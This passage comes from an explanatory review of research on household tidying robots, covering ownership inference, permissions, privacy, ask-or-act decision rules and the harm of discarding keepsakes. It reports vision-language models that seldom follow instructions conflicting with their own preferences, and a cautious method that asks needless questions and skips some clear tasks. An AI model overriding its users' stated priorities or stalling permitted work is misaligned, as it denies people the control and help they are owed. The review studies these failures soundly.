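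error = 1 − the highest score that the model gave to any of the object's true owners.

If Mary owns a book and the model gave her 0.9, the error is 0.1. The software sorts the error scores from smallest to largest and takes one of them as a cutoff. With N calibration objects and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff's position in the list is (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Hashimoto and colleagues set α at 20%, so with 19 calibration objects the position would be 20 × 0.8 = 16. Suppose the 19 error scores are

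0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, **0.35**, 0.48, 0.62, 0.80.

The 16th smallest is 0.35, so COIN would list everyone who scores at least 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 as a possible owner.

Suppose the two adults are Bob and Mary. For the mug on the coffee table, the model gives Bob 0.72, Mary 0.68 and Tom 0.15. Only Bob and Mary reach 0.65, so the list is Bob and Mary.

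If the mug comes from the same mix of objects as the 19, its error score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1st to 20th among all 20. It has a 16 in 20 chance of being among the 16 smallest, which puts it at or below the cutoff, so the list includes a true owner 80% of the time. This rate holds however poor the model's scores are, but poor scores raise the cutoff and make the lists longer.

A designer who finds one miss in five too many can choose a smaller α, but that takes more calibration objects. With 19 objects, the lowest possible miss rate is 5%, which requires using the largest error score as the cutoff. A 1% rate would need at least 99 objects, and someone in the household would have to say who owns each one before the robot could start.

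### Choosing a question and knowing when to stop

COIN uses a second number, uncertainty, to decide what to ask about and when to stop. An object's uncertainty is 1 minus the average score of the people on its list, so the mug's is 1 − (0.72 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.30. The robot asks about the object with the highest uncertainty, updates everything, and repeats.

The robot stops asking when its uncertainty about every object it hasn't asked about is at or below a separate cutoff, which also comes from the calibration objects. The cutoff is the calibration uncertainty at position (N + 1) × 0.05, rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 19 calibration objects, the position is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the cutoff is the smallest uncertainty. The robot would therefore keep asking until it was at least as sure of every remaining object as it had been of the clearest calibration object, or until it had asked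 about everything. The 80% rate affects this decision only indirectly, by determining who is on each object's list and therefore whose scores are averaged.

Hashimoto and colleagues describe the number of names on an object's list as the measure of uncertainty, but their formula averages the scores, which can give a different result. If the only name on the list is Bob, at 0.66, the object's uncertainty is 0.34, and the robot would ask about it before the mug, which has two possible owners. If Bob and Mary both score 0.95, the uncertainty is only 0.05, which is sensible if they share the object but not if one of those scores is wrong. If nobody reaches 0.65, the formula fails because it would divide by zero. A designer would need a separate rule for that case, and the sensible one is to have the robot ask.

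### What the guarantee covers

Hashimoto and colleagues state that the list will contain all of an object's true owners at least 80% of the time. Their method guarantees only that the list will contain at least one true owner that often, because the error score uses just the true owner the model scored highest.

Suppose Bob and Mary own a radio together, and the model gives Bob 0.90 and Mary 0.30. The error score is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, which counts as a good prediction. But with the threshold at 0.65, the list contains only Bob. If this happened with every shared object in the home, COIN could still meet its 80% rate without ever listing both owners of anything. Its guarantee covers listing at least one owner, which is the same as listing all of them only when an object has a single owner.

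A simple fix is to base the error score on the true owner whom the model scored lowest. The radio's error would then be 0.70, and the cutoff would rise to include owners like Mary. The stronger claim would hold, but the lists would be longer and the robot would probably ask more questions. The difference matters when one owner is relaxed about the robot and the other isn't, because a robot that has Bob's consent and has never listed Mary has no record of anyone else to consult.

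Either version also depends on new objects resembling the calibration objects. A guest's coat doesn't, and COIN can't list the guest as its owner because the guest isn't among the candidates. Hashimoto and colleagues leave new people and objects to future work. The rate is also an average over all objects, so the lists for one person's belongings could be wrong much more often even if the rate holds for the home as a whole.

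### Most of COIN's accuracy comes from its questions

The researchers tested COIN in a simulated house with 34 objects. They adapted seven days of activity (3,425 events) from HOMER, a dataset of household routines. They assigned the owners by hand and generated the usage so that some objects had one user, some had occasional borrowers, and some had several regular users. The main measure was subset accuracy, the share of objects for which a method identified exactly the right owners. The figures are averages over ten runs.

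| Method | Questions asked | Subset accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COIN | 28.4 | 98.8% |
| COIN without usage history | 32.5 | 98.8% |
| COIN without roles and occupations | 33.3 | 98.5% |
| ActOwL | 19.7 | 67.4% |
| Whoever used it most | 0 | 64.7% |
| Whoever used it last | 0 | 58.8% |
| COIN without questions | 0 | 57.4% |

COIN asked about 84% of the objects. Without questions, it was slightly worse at identifying owners than a rule that names whoever used the object most. That rule did well because it was right about every object with a single user, though it was right about only one in nine of the jointly used objects. Usage history and household roles each reduced the number of questions COIN asked by four or five.

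If COIN recorded every answer correctly, all its errors were among the five or six objects per run that it didn't ask about. An accuracy of 98.8% on 34 objects means about 0.4 errors per run, so it got roughly 93% of those objects right. That is a good score, but these were the objects it was most confident about, and it could use the answers about all the others. If a household tolerated only five questions, the results would be much less reliable.

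The researchers also show how one wrong guess can lead to another, because the language model uses the estimated owners of other objects as evidence. In one example, COIN still assigned Tom's cup to Mary after 20 questions. A tidying robot would then put the cup on Mary's shelf and follow her wishes for handling it.

### Watching instead of asking

A robot could avoid most of these questions by observing who handles what over days or weeks. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a system that does this on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The system recognises people and objects it has seen before and records each interaction it sees, with the place and time. When someone asks about an object, a language model looks up these records and decides whether the object belongs to a particular person, is shared, or has an unknown owner. The researchers instruct the model to treat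 drinking from, using or picking up an object as stronger evidence than just holding it or being near it, and to give more weight to repeated or recent interactions.

Huber and colleagues tested COOL on three hours of a television sitcom, in which characters change clothes and pass things around. It answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. When they made the system mix up people's identities, accuracy fell to 50%, so it depends heavily on recognising who is who. COOL also answered every ownership question correctly in a simulated office, but there were only five.

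For the physical test, the robot drew on ten hours of ordinary activity in an office with ten people and 20 objects. It then received commands such as "Go to Simba's ball". It reached the right object in 37 of 40 runs that depended on ownership, including some where two backpacks looked alike. The researchers had made sure that the robot's memory contained the observations it needed for each run. The robot only drove to the objects and didn't pick anything up, so a wrong answer only led to a wasted trip.

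COOL can answer "unknown", in which case a cautious tidying robot could leave the object alone. But observation shows who uses an object much more directly than who owns it. If Tom has borrowed his father's laptop every afternoon since the robot arrived, the records will show that he has used it repeatedly and recently, and COOL's instructions would favour Tom as the owner. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the ownership of borrowed objects remains uncertain and suggest asking people to confirm it.

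### From ownership to permission

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, give an example of how much a person can convey in one answer: "This is my cup; I use it for coffee every morning." A robot can learn from this who owns the cup and what it is used for, but not whether it may touch the cup. In their study, 18 people tidied objects in a mock home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. Eleven preferred the robot to ask its questions during the task rather than afterwards or not at all.

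Sometimes the robot can work out what is permitted without knowing who the owner is. Suppose it has narrowed the mug down to Bob or Mary, and each has said whether it may handle their things:

| Bob | Mary | What the robot should do with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Allows it | Allows it | Put it away without asking |
| Allows it | Forbids it | Ask whose it is, or leave it |
| Forbids it | Forbids it | Leave it without asking |

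Whose mug it is matters only in the middle row. A robot using COIN might ask in all three cases, because COIN measures uncertainty about ownership but not whether the answer matters. A designer who applied COIN's lists to permissions in this way could probably avoid many of its 28 questions, especially in a household where most people are happy for the robot to move most things.

The robot also needs a way to determine whose permission counts. Tan and colleagues' system stores any permission a human instructor gives, without checking whether that person had the right to give it. Tan and colleagues list borrowing and the rights and duties of owners among the things the system can't yet represent. A record of consent would have to include who gave it, for which object and action, and until when. The system's norms do distinguish between actions, so a parent could let the robot pick up a child's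 drawings but not throw them away. COIN's household roles could also help. If Tom is recorded as a schoolchild, the robot could check with a parent before acting on his permission to move the laptop.

### Places and things the robot should not look at

Tan and colleagues' rule language can refer to areas as well as owners, so a user could forbid the robot to pick up anything in the study. None of the rules they tested did this. Such a rule would restrict only what the robot picks up, so the robot could still enter the study and look around. To keep a room private, the system would need rules that can also forbid entering and looking.

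A no-go area is fairly easy to enforce, because the robot only has to know its own location. Private objects are harder to protect because people move them. A ban on entering the bedroom no longer protects a diary left on the coffee table. A rule about the diary itself works only if the robot looks closely enough to recognise it, and the robot may have to read an envelope to tell whose letter it is. A designer could avoid some of this inspection by having the robot treat whole categories, such as notebooks and loose papers, as private until someone says otherwise. The robot would then leave a lot of paper lying about, including some rubbish.

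The systems that infer ownership add to the problem, because they need to see who handles what. COIN assumes that cameras have already produced a written log of everyone's interactions with each object. COOL sends the robot towards rooms where it predicts people will be using things, and in a 4.5-hour trial the robot spent more time where people were active. In a home, that could mean following the residents around. COOL stores written descriptions and numerical summaries of appearance instead of images, but those summaries can still identify people, so Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone involved. They also call for limits on what such systems collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. A household that wants the robot to observe as little as possible would do better to answer its questions instead.

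### When residents disagree

Suppose Mary asks the robot to clear the coffee table, but one of the mugs on it belongs to Bob, who has told the robot never to touch his things. In Tan and colleagues' demonstration, the robot refused one person's command when following it would break a norm protecting another person's property. If Bob and Mary owned the mug together, a norm covering Bob's things would still apply, so each co-owner would have a veto. This cautious default works well enough for a mug, which does little harm if left on the table. It works less well for a jigsaw that covers the only table large enough for dinner, because leaving it there also goes against somebody's wishes. Tan and colleagues leave conflicts between norms to other work.

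Where no rule settles the matter, the model that plans the robot's actions must choose. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, studied how such models choose when different values favour different actions. They generated 8,707 household scenes, each with an image, a description of the robot's task and an average of about seven possible actions. In one scene, the robot is clearing a storage area into bins for donation or disposal, and the owner has stopped to look through a box of mementos. A language model labelled each action by describing how each person affected might react to it, then naming the value it served, such as safety, efficiency or privacy.

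The researchers tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use, asking each to choose the most appropriate action. The models tended to favour actions that promoted safety or fitted in with people's routines, and seldom favoured those that protected privacy or sensitive information. This is a bad sign for a robot that works among people's letters and photographs, though it doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since safety should often come first.

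Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. The models chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when this value matched the action they had already preferred, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted with that preference. In the conflicting case, six of the ten models did worse than random choice, which would have scored about 20%. Misunderstanding explains only part of this, because even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction at most 29% of the time.

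Most of these models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones that companies offer in late 2026. Training can also reduce the fault. After the researchers trained one of the smallest models on part of their dataset, it followed conflicting instructions in new scenes 78% of the time, up from 18%. But the test covers conflicts between values, and most of the images show only one person, so it provides little evidence about how a model would choose between Bob's wishes and Mary's.

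If a model doesn't follow instructions that conflict with its preferences, writing "respect Bob's privacy" in its prompt won't do much to protect Bob's mug. A safer design uses a separate program to check every planned action against the stored permissions and block the forbidden ones. Tan and colleagues' robot similarly checks its database before it acts. This kind of check works regardless of the model's preferences, as long as the robot has correctly identified the mug as Bob's.

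## When to ask, when to act and which question to ask

A robot that handles only what the household permits will still be unsure where some of those objects go. It could ask about all of them, but COIN needed 28 questions for a house with 34 objects, and few people would want to answer that many. To ask less without making many more mistakes, the robot has to weigh how much a question would bother the person against how bad a mistake would be.

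### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the robot is holding a jar and thinks there is a probability p that it belongs on the lower pantry shelf. If the robot is wrong, someone will spend five minutes looking for the jar. Answering a question takes one minute and settles the matter. The expected cost of acting is 5 × (1 − p), so the robot should act without asking when

5 × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.8.

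Suppose a question takes one minute of a person's time and a mistake takes five. If a robot is 90% sure it is right, acting will take half a minute of the person's time on average, so it should act. At 70%, the average is a minute and a half, so it should ask. In general, the robot should act when its confidence is above 1 − (time per question ÷ time per mistake). This threshold is 50% if a mistake takes two minutes and 95% if it takes twenty. A robot should therefore be much surer before it throws something away than before it shelves it.

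If the robot misunderstands one answer in ten, the average penalty for asking is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, and the threshold falls to 0.7. If one answer determines where three jars go, the penalty for a mistake is 15 and the threshold rises to about 0.93. The robot should therefore be more willing to ask about a rule it will use often than about a single odd object.

The robot can also leave an object alone, which changes the calculation for the shirt on the chair. Let p now be the probability that its owner just dropped it there, and suppose that leaving a dropped shirt out costs 2:

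| Action | Owner dropped it | Owner laid it out for tomorrow | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it away | 0 | 5 | 5 × (1 − p) |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it | 2 | 0 | 2 × p |

The robot should leave the shirt if p is below 0.5, ask if p is between 0.5 and 0.8, and put it away if p is higher. In a household that cares less about stray clothes, the penalty for leaving a dropped shirt out might be only 1. Leaving it would then never carry a higher penalty than asking, so the robot should never ask about shirts. It should put one away if p is above 5/6 and otherwise leave it.

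These thresholds work only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning the robot is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90%. A robot that is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% will act on many guesses it should have checked. A designer also can't use APOLLO's margin as p, because the margin is the gap between two scores, not the chance of being right.

### CATWAY's table of costs

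Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the same reasoning to robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It is infeasible if the robot lacks an object, place or ability that it needs. It is unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone who isn't entitled to give it, such as a child who tells the robot to shred a parent's post. The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse. A loss matrix, a table of what each action costs in each situation, determines which:

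| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Derner chose the numbers to express priorities, and a household could choose others. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 because a person who insists might persuade the robot to follow it.

The thresholds follow from the table. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous. Executing it costs 5 × (1 − p) on average, and asking costs 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. The robot should execute when

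5 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 5/6, or about 0.83.

This threshold is slightly higher than the 0.8 for the jar because the penalty in the table is zero for a question about an instruction that really is ambiguous. If every question had a penalty of 1, the threshold would be 0.8 again.

Now suppose the instruction is either clear or unsafe. Executing costs 20 × (1 − p), and asking costs p + 2 × (1 − p). The robot should execute when

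18 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 18/19, or about 0.95.

When p is below 0.4, the robot refuses, because the penalty for refusing, 4p, is lower than the penalty for asking. Between 0.4 and 0.95, it asks. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, the robot never refuses, because asking has the lower penalty in both columns.

With all four possibilities in play, the robot executes only if

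P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).

Suppose two instructions are each 90% likely to be clear and 2% likely to be infeasible. If the first is 6% likely to be ambiguous and 2% likely to be unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.70 and the robot executes the instruction. If the second is 4% likely to be ambiguous and 4% likely to be unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.96 and the robot asks. A robot that considered only its confidence in the most likely answer would treat both instructions the same way, because that confidence is 90% for each.

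Because the costs are in a separate table, a household can also change them without retraining anything. If the cost of executing an unsafe instruction were 100 instead of 20, the second threshold would rise from 18/19 to 98/99 and the threshold for refusing would stay at 0.4, so the robot would ask more often without refusing more often.

### Where CATWAY gets its probabilities

CATWAY has a language model classify each instruction ten times and then rate, from 0 to 1, how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A statistical formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns the ten classifications and three ratings into four probabilities.

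The ratings are necessary because the votes vary so little. Depending on the model, all ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting. If the robot relied on the votes alone, ten votes for "clear" would give it no way to tell the other three conditions apart, so it would assign each the same probability, r. By the rule above, it would execute only if 1 − 3r > 25r, which means P(clear) has to exceed 25/28, or about 0.89. Every instruction with ten "clear" votes would get the same P(clear), so the robot would execute either all of them or none. In two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, P(clear) was too low, and the robot never executed a clear instruction. Adding the ratings solved this, because they differ from one instruction to the next even when the votes don't.

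### What CATWAY saved

Derner tested three small models, each with and without a reasoning step, on 441 further household instructions. The table shows the average loss per instruction. The last row is calculated from the mix of instructions in the test.

| Method | Model calls per decision | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 |
| CATWAY-Lite, with one set of stated probabilities instead of ten votes | 2 | 0.325 |
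| Telling the model the costs and having it choose | 1 | 0.573 |
| Having the model write a plan and taking its first step | 1 | 0.816 |
| Having the model choose, without the costs | 1 | 0.827 |
| Asking about everything | 0 | 1.020 |

Almost none of the saving came from preventing dangerous actions. In 852 decisions about unsafe instructions, some from outside the household set, CATWAY executed none, but a model that chose for itself executed only one. That model must have lost most of its points on less serious mistakes, such as guessing what an ambiguous instruction meant. CATWAY avoided more of these partly by asking more often. It asked questions about 29% of the household instructions, compared with 23% for the model choosing for itself, and it executed only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92%. Users would have to put up with some needless questions.

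The comparison also favours CATWAY because it was fitted to 432 labelled examples, while the three one-call methods were given none. A simpler rule fitted to the same examples, which acts whenever confidence passes a single threshold, scored 0.367. CATWAY was reliably better than this rule in only two of the six set-ups. When Derner applied both unchanged to instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, neither was reliably better.

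All of these tests used only text. The models read a list of the room's contents, a script answered their questions, and no robot carried out any plan. A tidying robot also gets few instructions about individual objects, so to use CATWAY's method, its designer would have to replace the four conditions with ones that suit objects, such as "belongs in the drawer", "should stay" and "off-limits", and collect labelled examples of each. The same arithmetic would work, but the probabilities might be less accurate.

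### Counting options instead of costs

In KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023), a language model scores several candidate actions, and conformal prediction, which COIN uses to list possible owners, sets the minimum score for keeping an action. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks for help if there are several.

The cost of a mistake plays no part in this. Suppose an action needs a score of at least 0.15 to stay on the list, the scores are good estimates of probability, and a question costs 1:

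| Object | Likeliest place | Second place | Cost of a mistake | KnowNo | Cost-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea towel | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 | Asks | Acts (expected cost 0.4) |
| Kitchen knife | 0.90 | 0.10 | 20 | Acts | Asks (expected cost 2.0) |

KnowNo asks about the towel, where a mistake would hardly matter, but guesses where the knife goes and may put it in a drawer that a toddler can reach. A designer could set a lower error rate for knives, but would have to pick that rate by hand.

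Like COIN, KnowNo can keep to its chosen error rate even if the model's scores are poor. The cost-based rule has no such protection, so a robot that is overconfident about the knife will act when it should ask. Derner compared the two approaches by adapting KnowNo's kind of list to the ten votes, whereas KnowNo itself lists candidate plans and uses the model's own word probabilities. The adapted version had a mean loss of 0.399 on household instructions, worse than CATWAY's 0.277, but did equally well on the factory and delivery instructions.

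### When an answer would not help

KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it decides to do. A robot may know perfectly well that a shirt goes in the drawer and be unable to fold it, in which case a question about where it goes is useless. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, describe a system called UPS that distinguishes the two problems:

1. The robot's controller, a program trained on demonstrations, proposes ten possible movements.
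2. A second program predicts what each movement would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words.
3. The vision-language model scores the outcomes against the instruction, along with a further option, "none of the above".
4. Conformal prediction turns the scores into a list. If the list contains a single movement, the robot makes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the robot learns from the correction.

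The model's scores were badly overconfident at first. For example, if someone says to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve them even though the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the person could mean before it looks at the movements.

They tested the system on a robot arm that sorted cups into bins for clean and dirty ones and fitted blocks into holes. When instructions were ambiguous, the system succeeded 15 percentage points more often than a similar one that never asked questions. On the cup task, people had to control the arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. The 6% counts each spoken question as a single step, which favors a system that asks questions. UPS still gives all mistakes the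 same weight, so a mistake with the towel would count as much as one with the knife. But a designer could add its "none of the above" option to a rule that weights mistakes by their severity and treats taking over the controls as a greater burden than answering a question.

### Choosing the most informative question

Once the robot has decided to ask, it has to choose a question. TidyBot's example garments, with yellow and white ones in the drawer and a purple and a black shirt in the closet, fit at least four rules once trousers come into it:

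| Rule | Black socks | White trousers | Black trousers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dark clothes in the closet, the rest in the drawer | closet | drawer | closet |
| B. Dark shirts in the closet, the rest in the drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| C. Light shirts and all socks in the drawer, the rest in the closet | drawer | closet | closet |
| D. Light shirts and light socks in the drawer, the rest in the closet | closet | closet | closet |

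Suppose the robot thinks all four rules are equally likely. Its uncertainty is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Information gain, which ActOwL also uses to choose its questions, is how much a question is expected to reduce this uncertainty.

The question "Do black socks go in the drawer?" splits the rules evenly. A yes leaves B and C, and a no leaves A and D. Either way, two rules remain, with 1 bit of uncertainty between them, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

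Asking "Do black trousers go in the drawer?" separates one of the four rules from the other three. A yes has a 1/4 chance and leaves only rule B. A no has a 3/4 chance and leaves three rules, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, down from 2 bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits.

A robot that asks about black socks and then white trousers always identifies the rule in two questions, while one that tests the rules one at a time needs 2.25 on average. The gap grows with the number of rules. With 16, a robot that rules out half the remaining rules with each question needs four questions, while testing them one at a time takes more than eight on average.

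The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. Suppose the robot has only a pair of black trousers to put away. Three of the four rules put them in the closet, so acting on that guess has an expected cost of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. Asking about the trousers has a cost of 1 and tells the robot where they go. Asking about socks gains more information, but if the answer is yes, the robot is left with B and C, which disagree about the trousers. Averaged over both answers, the expected cost of then acting is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, the same as before it asked. The answer would be useful later, when the robot has socks to put away, so the better choice depends on how far ahead it should plan.

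For the task at hand, a robot can rank questions by how much the answers would improve its next action. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) does this for a robot that fetches objects people point at. For each yes-or-no question, the robot estimates how likely it would be to pick the right object after hearing the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the best question only if that question scores higher than acting immediately. In one case, it gave two bottles probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41 and asked which was meant. Allowing one question raised the number of successful plans from 20 to 22 in 24 runs (83.3% to 91.7%), so the evidence of a benefit is slight.

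### How APRICOT questions a user

Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, use information gain to learn how someone organises a fridge. The user first shows the robot two examples of putting groceries away, and a vision-language model puts them into words. APRICOT then works as follows:

1. A language model writes five candidate preferences that fit both examples. Each starts with a probability of 1/5.
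2. For each candidate, the software plans where to put the new groceries. It then scores every plan against every candidate by the share of objects that the candidate would accept.
3. If one plan suits all the candidates that are still likely, the robot stops asking and follows it.
4. Otherwise, it chooses from 20 yes-or-no questions that a language model has written, two for each pair of candidates. To predict the answers, a language model plays a user with each preference in turn.
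5. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain, updates the probabilities and goes back to step 3.

The stopping rule saves questions because the robot doesn't have to find out which preference is right if all the candidates lead to the same plan. In the clothing example, a robot with only a navy shirt to put away would ask nothing, since the shirt goes in the closet under all four rules.

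"Suits" allows some error. For each candidate, the software calculates how far a plan falls short of the best available one, then averages these shortfalls, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. The robot stops asking when the average is 0.07 or less. Suppose it has six groceries to place and five equally likely candidates, and one plan is perfect for four of them but misplaces two items under the fifth. The average shortfall is 1/5 × 2/6 ≈ 0.067, so the robot asks nothing. With three items misplaced, the average would be 0.1, and it would ask. The rule counts every misplaced item equally, whether it is raw chicken or a lemon.

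Preparing the candidates, plans and questions took almost ten minutes with 2024 models. After that, each question came almost instantly. A robot could do this preparation before the user gets home with the shopping.

### How often APRICOT learned the right preference

Wang and colleagues generated 100 test cases with written preferences and used a language model to simulate the user. They counted a learned preference as correct if the plan based on it completely satisfied the true preference.

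| Method | Correct preferences | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |
| A language model chooses among the same candidates and decides what to ask | 43% | about 4 |
| A language model runs the whole conversation | 39% | about 7.7 |
| Summarise the examples, as TidyBot does | 35% | 0 |

The second method starts with the same candidates as APRICOT but scores lower, which shows that it helps to choose questions and interpret answers by calculation. Its language model sometimes misread a plain "no" and picked the wrong candidate. The third method asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT and did only slightly better than asking none.

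APRICOT assumes that its five candidates include the user's true preference, or one that leads to the same plans. This assumption was false in 11 of its 42 failures. In such cases, the robot can't find the right preference whatever the user answers, because it divides all the probability among five wrong candidates and one of them ends up the most probable. A sixth candidate meaning "none of these", like the extra option in UPS, would let the robot detect when the answers fit none of the five. Wang and colleagues suggest having the robot add candidates as it hears more answers.

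Another nine failures happened because the simulated user answered wrongly. If a real person had answered correctly and nothing else had gone wrong, the score would have been 67%. In eight more failures, the software and the language model disagreed about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. The same disagreement occurs in real households, so a robot that asks where the vegetables go may get a truthful answer and apply it to the wrong things.

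A stricter stopping rule made the robot ask more questions, but it lowered accuracy for the more complicated preferences, such as those with exceptions, because every extra question was another chance for a wrong answer. The robot can also stop too soon. In five of nine trials with real groceries, it asked no questions, and it got the preference wrong in two of those five. In both, its five candidate preferences had led to the same plan, which the user would have rejected.

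### When to interrupt someone

So far, this section has treated all questions as equally burdensome, but the burden depends on what the person is doing. The best evidence on this for tidying comes from Hu and colleagues' smart-glasses study of EgoAsk. Each of the 18 participants put away three sets of five objects. In one round, the robot asked about each object while the person handled it. In another, it saved its questions until the end. In both, it could ask up to three questions about each object. In the third, it asked nothing, and people decided for themselves what to tell it.

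People rated each round from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more burden:

| | Questions during tidying | Questions afterwards | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.09 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.56 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
| Interruption | 3.20 | 2.28 | 2.52 |

Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three rounds, though a study of 18 people could miss a modest difference. The kind of effort did change. When the robot asked nothing, people worried about what they had left out, and one said they wouldn't have thought to explain what they used a laptop for. When it asked afterwards, they had to think back, and one walked over to the table to look at an object again. Questions during tidying scored higher for interruption, but this is weaker evidence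 because the three rounds didn't differ reliably on that measure overall.

Eleven people preferred questions during tidying, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred none. Some who liked being asked on the spot said that it made them pause. One said they would "rather be interrupted a few times on the spot" than worry later about what the robot had missed. Others found the many detailed questions disruptive, or wanted to sit down somewhere comfortable first. One had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. Another wanted to be able to pause the questions when busy.

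EgoAsk gives each possible question two scores from 0 to 2, one for how closely it relates to what the person is doing and one for how much the answer would help the robot later, then multiplies them. Asking what someone drinks from a cup scores well while they are drinking from it. But the score doesn't include how inconvenient it would be to answer, and the software doesn't check that the question is still timely before asking it. Hu and colleagues recommend adding this check and postponing or dropping the question if it isn't. They also recommend that the robot repeat back what it has learned. One participant complained that "Okay, I've remembered it" didn't make clear what the robot had remembered.

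The study didn't measure whether the timing of questions affected how much, or how accurately, the robot learned. Its participants were 19 to 33 years old and were doing the tidying themselves, holding each object when the question came. The owner of a tidying robot is more likely to be cooking or on the phone in another room. A question about a mug would probably be a worse interruption then, because it would be unrelated to what the owner was doing. The owner also couldn't see which mug the robot meant, so asking on the spot would lose its main advantage.

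A home robot could put off most of its questions. If answering is four times as disruptive when the person is on a call as when they are free, the robot can leave a shirt it is unsure about on the chair until the call ends, then ask all its questions together. Waiting does little harm to a shirt, but a carton of milk could spoil. The robot could also show a photograph of each object where it was found, so that the person doesn't have to recall it.

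## Throwing things away

A robot that saves its questions for the evening can still act on the answers, unless it has already thrown the object away. If it puts the child's drawing in the recycling, the family has until the next collection to rescue it, or less if other waste ruins it first. They may not notice in time, because they don't use a drawing regularly the way they use a shirt.

Software for tidying robots doesn't always distinguish throwing something away from putting it away. Wu and colleagues include a recycling bin among TidyBot's possible places, alongside a sofa and a drawer. In one of the worked examples they give the language model, clothes go on the sofa and cans go in the recycling bin, and the robot uses the same command for a soda can as for a pair of jeans. The label "soda can" doesn't show whether the can is empty, so the robot could throw away a full one. A penalty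 on irreversible changes wouldn't solve this problem, because it would also discourage the robot from throwing out real rubbish.

### Things that look like rubbish

Many people keep things that a stranger would throw away. *The developmental origins of hoarding disorder in adolescence* compares what adolescents with and without hoarding problems save. Of the 46 without, 26% saved letters or postcards, 24% saved tickets, 22% saved receipts and 11% saved plastic bags. A robot that assumed an adolescent didn't want receipts, because most don't save them, would be wrong about one in five times.

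Price is also a poor guide to what a person wants to keep. In *Behavioral interactions and emotional engagement with loss-related objects in bereavement*, 208 of 250 bereaved people had kept something after the death. More of them had kept everyday personal things, such as a comb, hair clips, a radio or a mug (18%), than jewellery and accessories (13%). A robot that kept jewellery but threw away everyday personal things would be discarding the more common kind of keepsake.

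A damaged object can still be valuable to its owner. Archaeologists have found mended brooches, buckles and pots at many sites from the fifth to the fifteenth century, and *The Ties That Bind* suggests that people may have chosen to keep them after they broke. Sometimes an object is valuable because of something a cleaner would remove. A foster child in *Understanding the Subjective Well-Being of 10-and-11-year Old Foster Children in Wales* named a blanket as their most important possession. The child had owned it since birth and had never washed it, because it smelled of home. A robot could permanently damage that blanket by washing it, without throwing anything away.

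A language model's general knowledge can make these mistakes more likely. *Growing from Exploration* (2024) prints the log of a robot that had to clear a table by putting rubbish in the bin and useful objects on a shelf. The five objects on the table included a water bottle and a sheet of white paper. The planning software started from the assumption that paper is usually rubbish, then queried a second program that describes the scene. That program's answer named only the bottle as rubbish, but an attached list also included the paper. The planner classed both as rubbish and went on to look for the bin, without checking whether there was anything on the paper. A robot that works this way could easily throw away the child's drawing.

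### When someone else clears out your things

Some of the most detailed evidence of how wrongly discarding someone's belongings can affect them comes from people with hoarding disorder, who have persistent difficulty parting with possessions. For *Exploring experiences of forced clearances in people with hoarding difficulties*, Parker, Waddington and Gregory (2026) interviewed nine people whose belongings others had removed against their wishes. Relatives had carried out four of the clearances. Seven of the nine people scored above a questionnaire's cut-off for clinically significant distress, including two whose clearances were 32 and 37 years earlier.

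One person scored zero on the questionnaire and accepted that the relative had meant well, but had still driven around after the clearance, looking in bins for the missing things. Another lost their only memento of someone who had died, stopped trusting their parents and began hoarding more. A third couldn't remember everything that had been in their storage unit, so they couldn't have listed what was gone.

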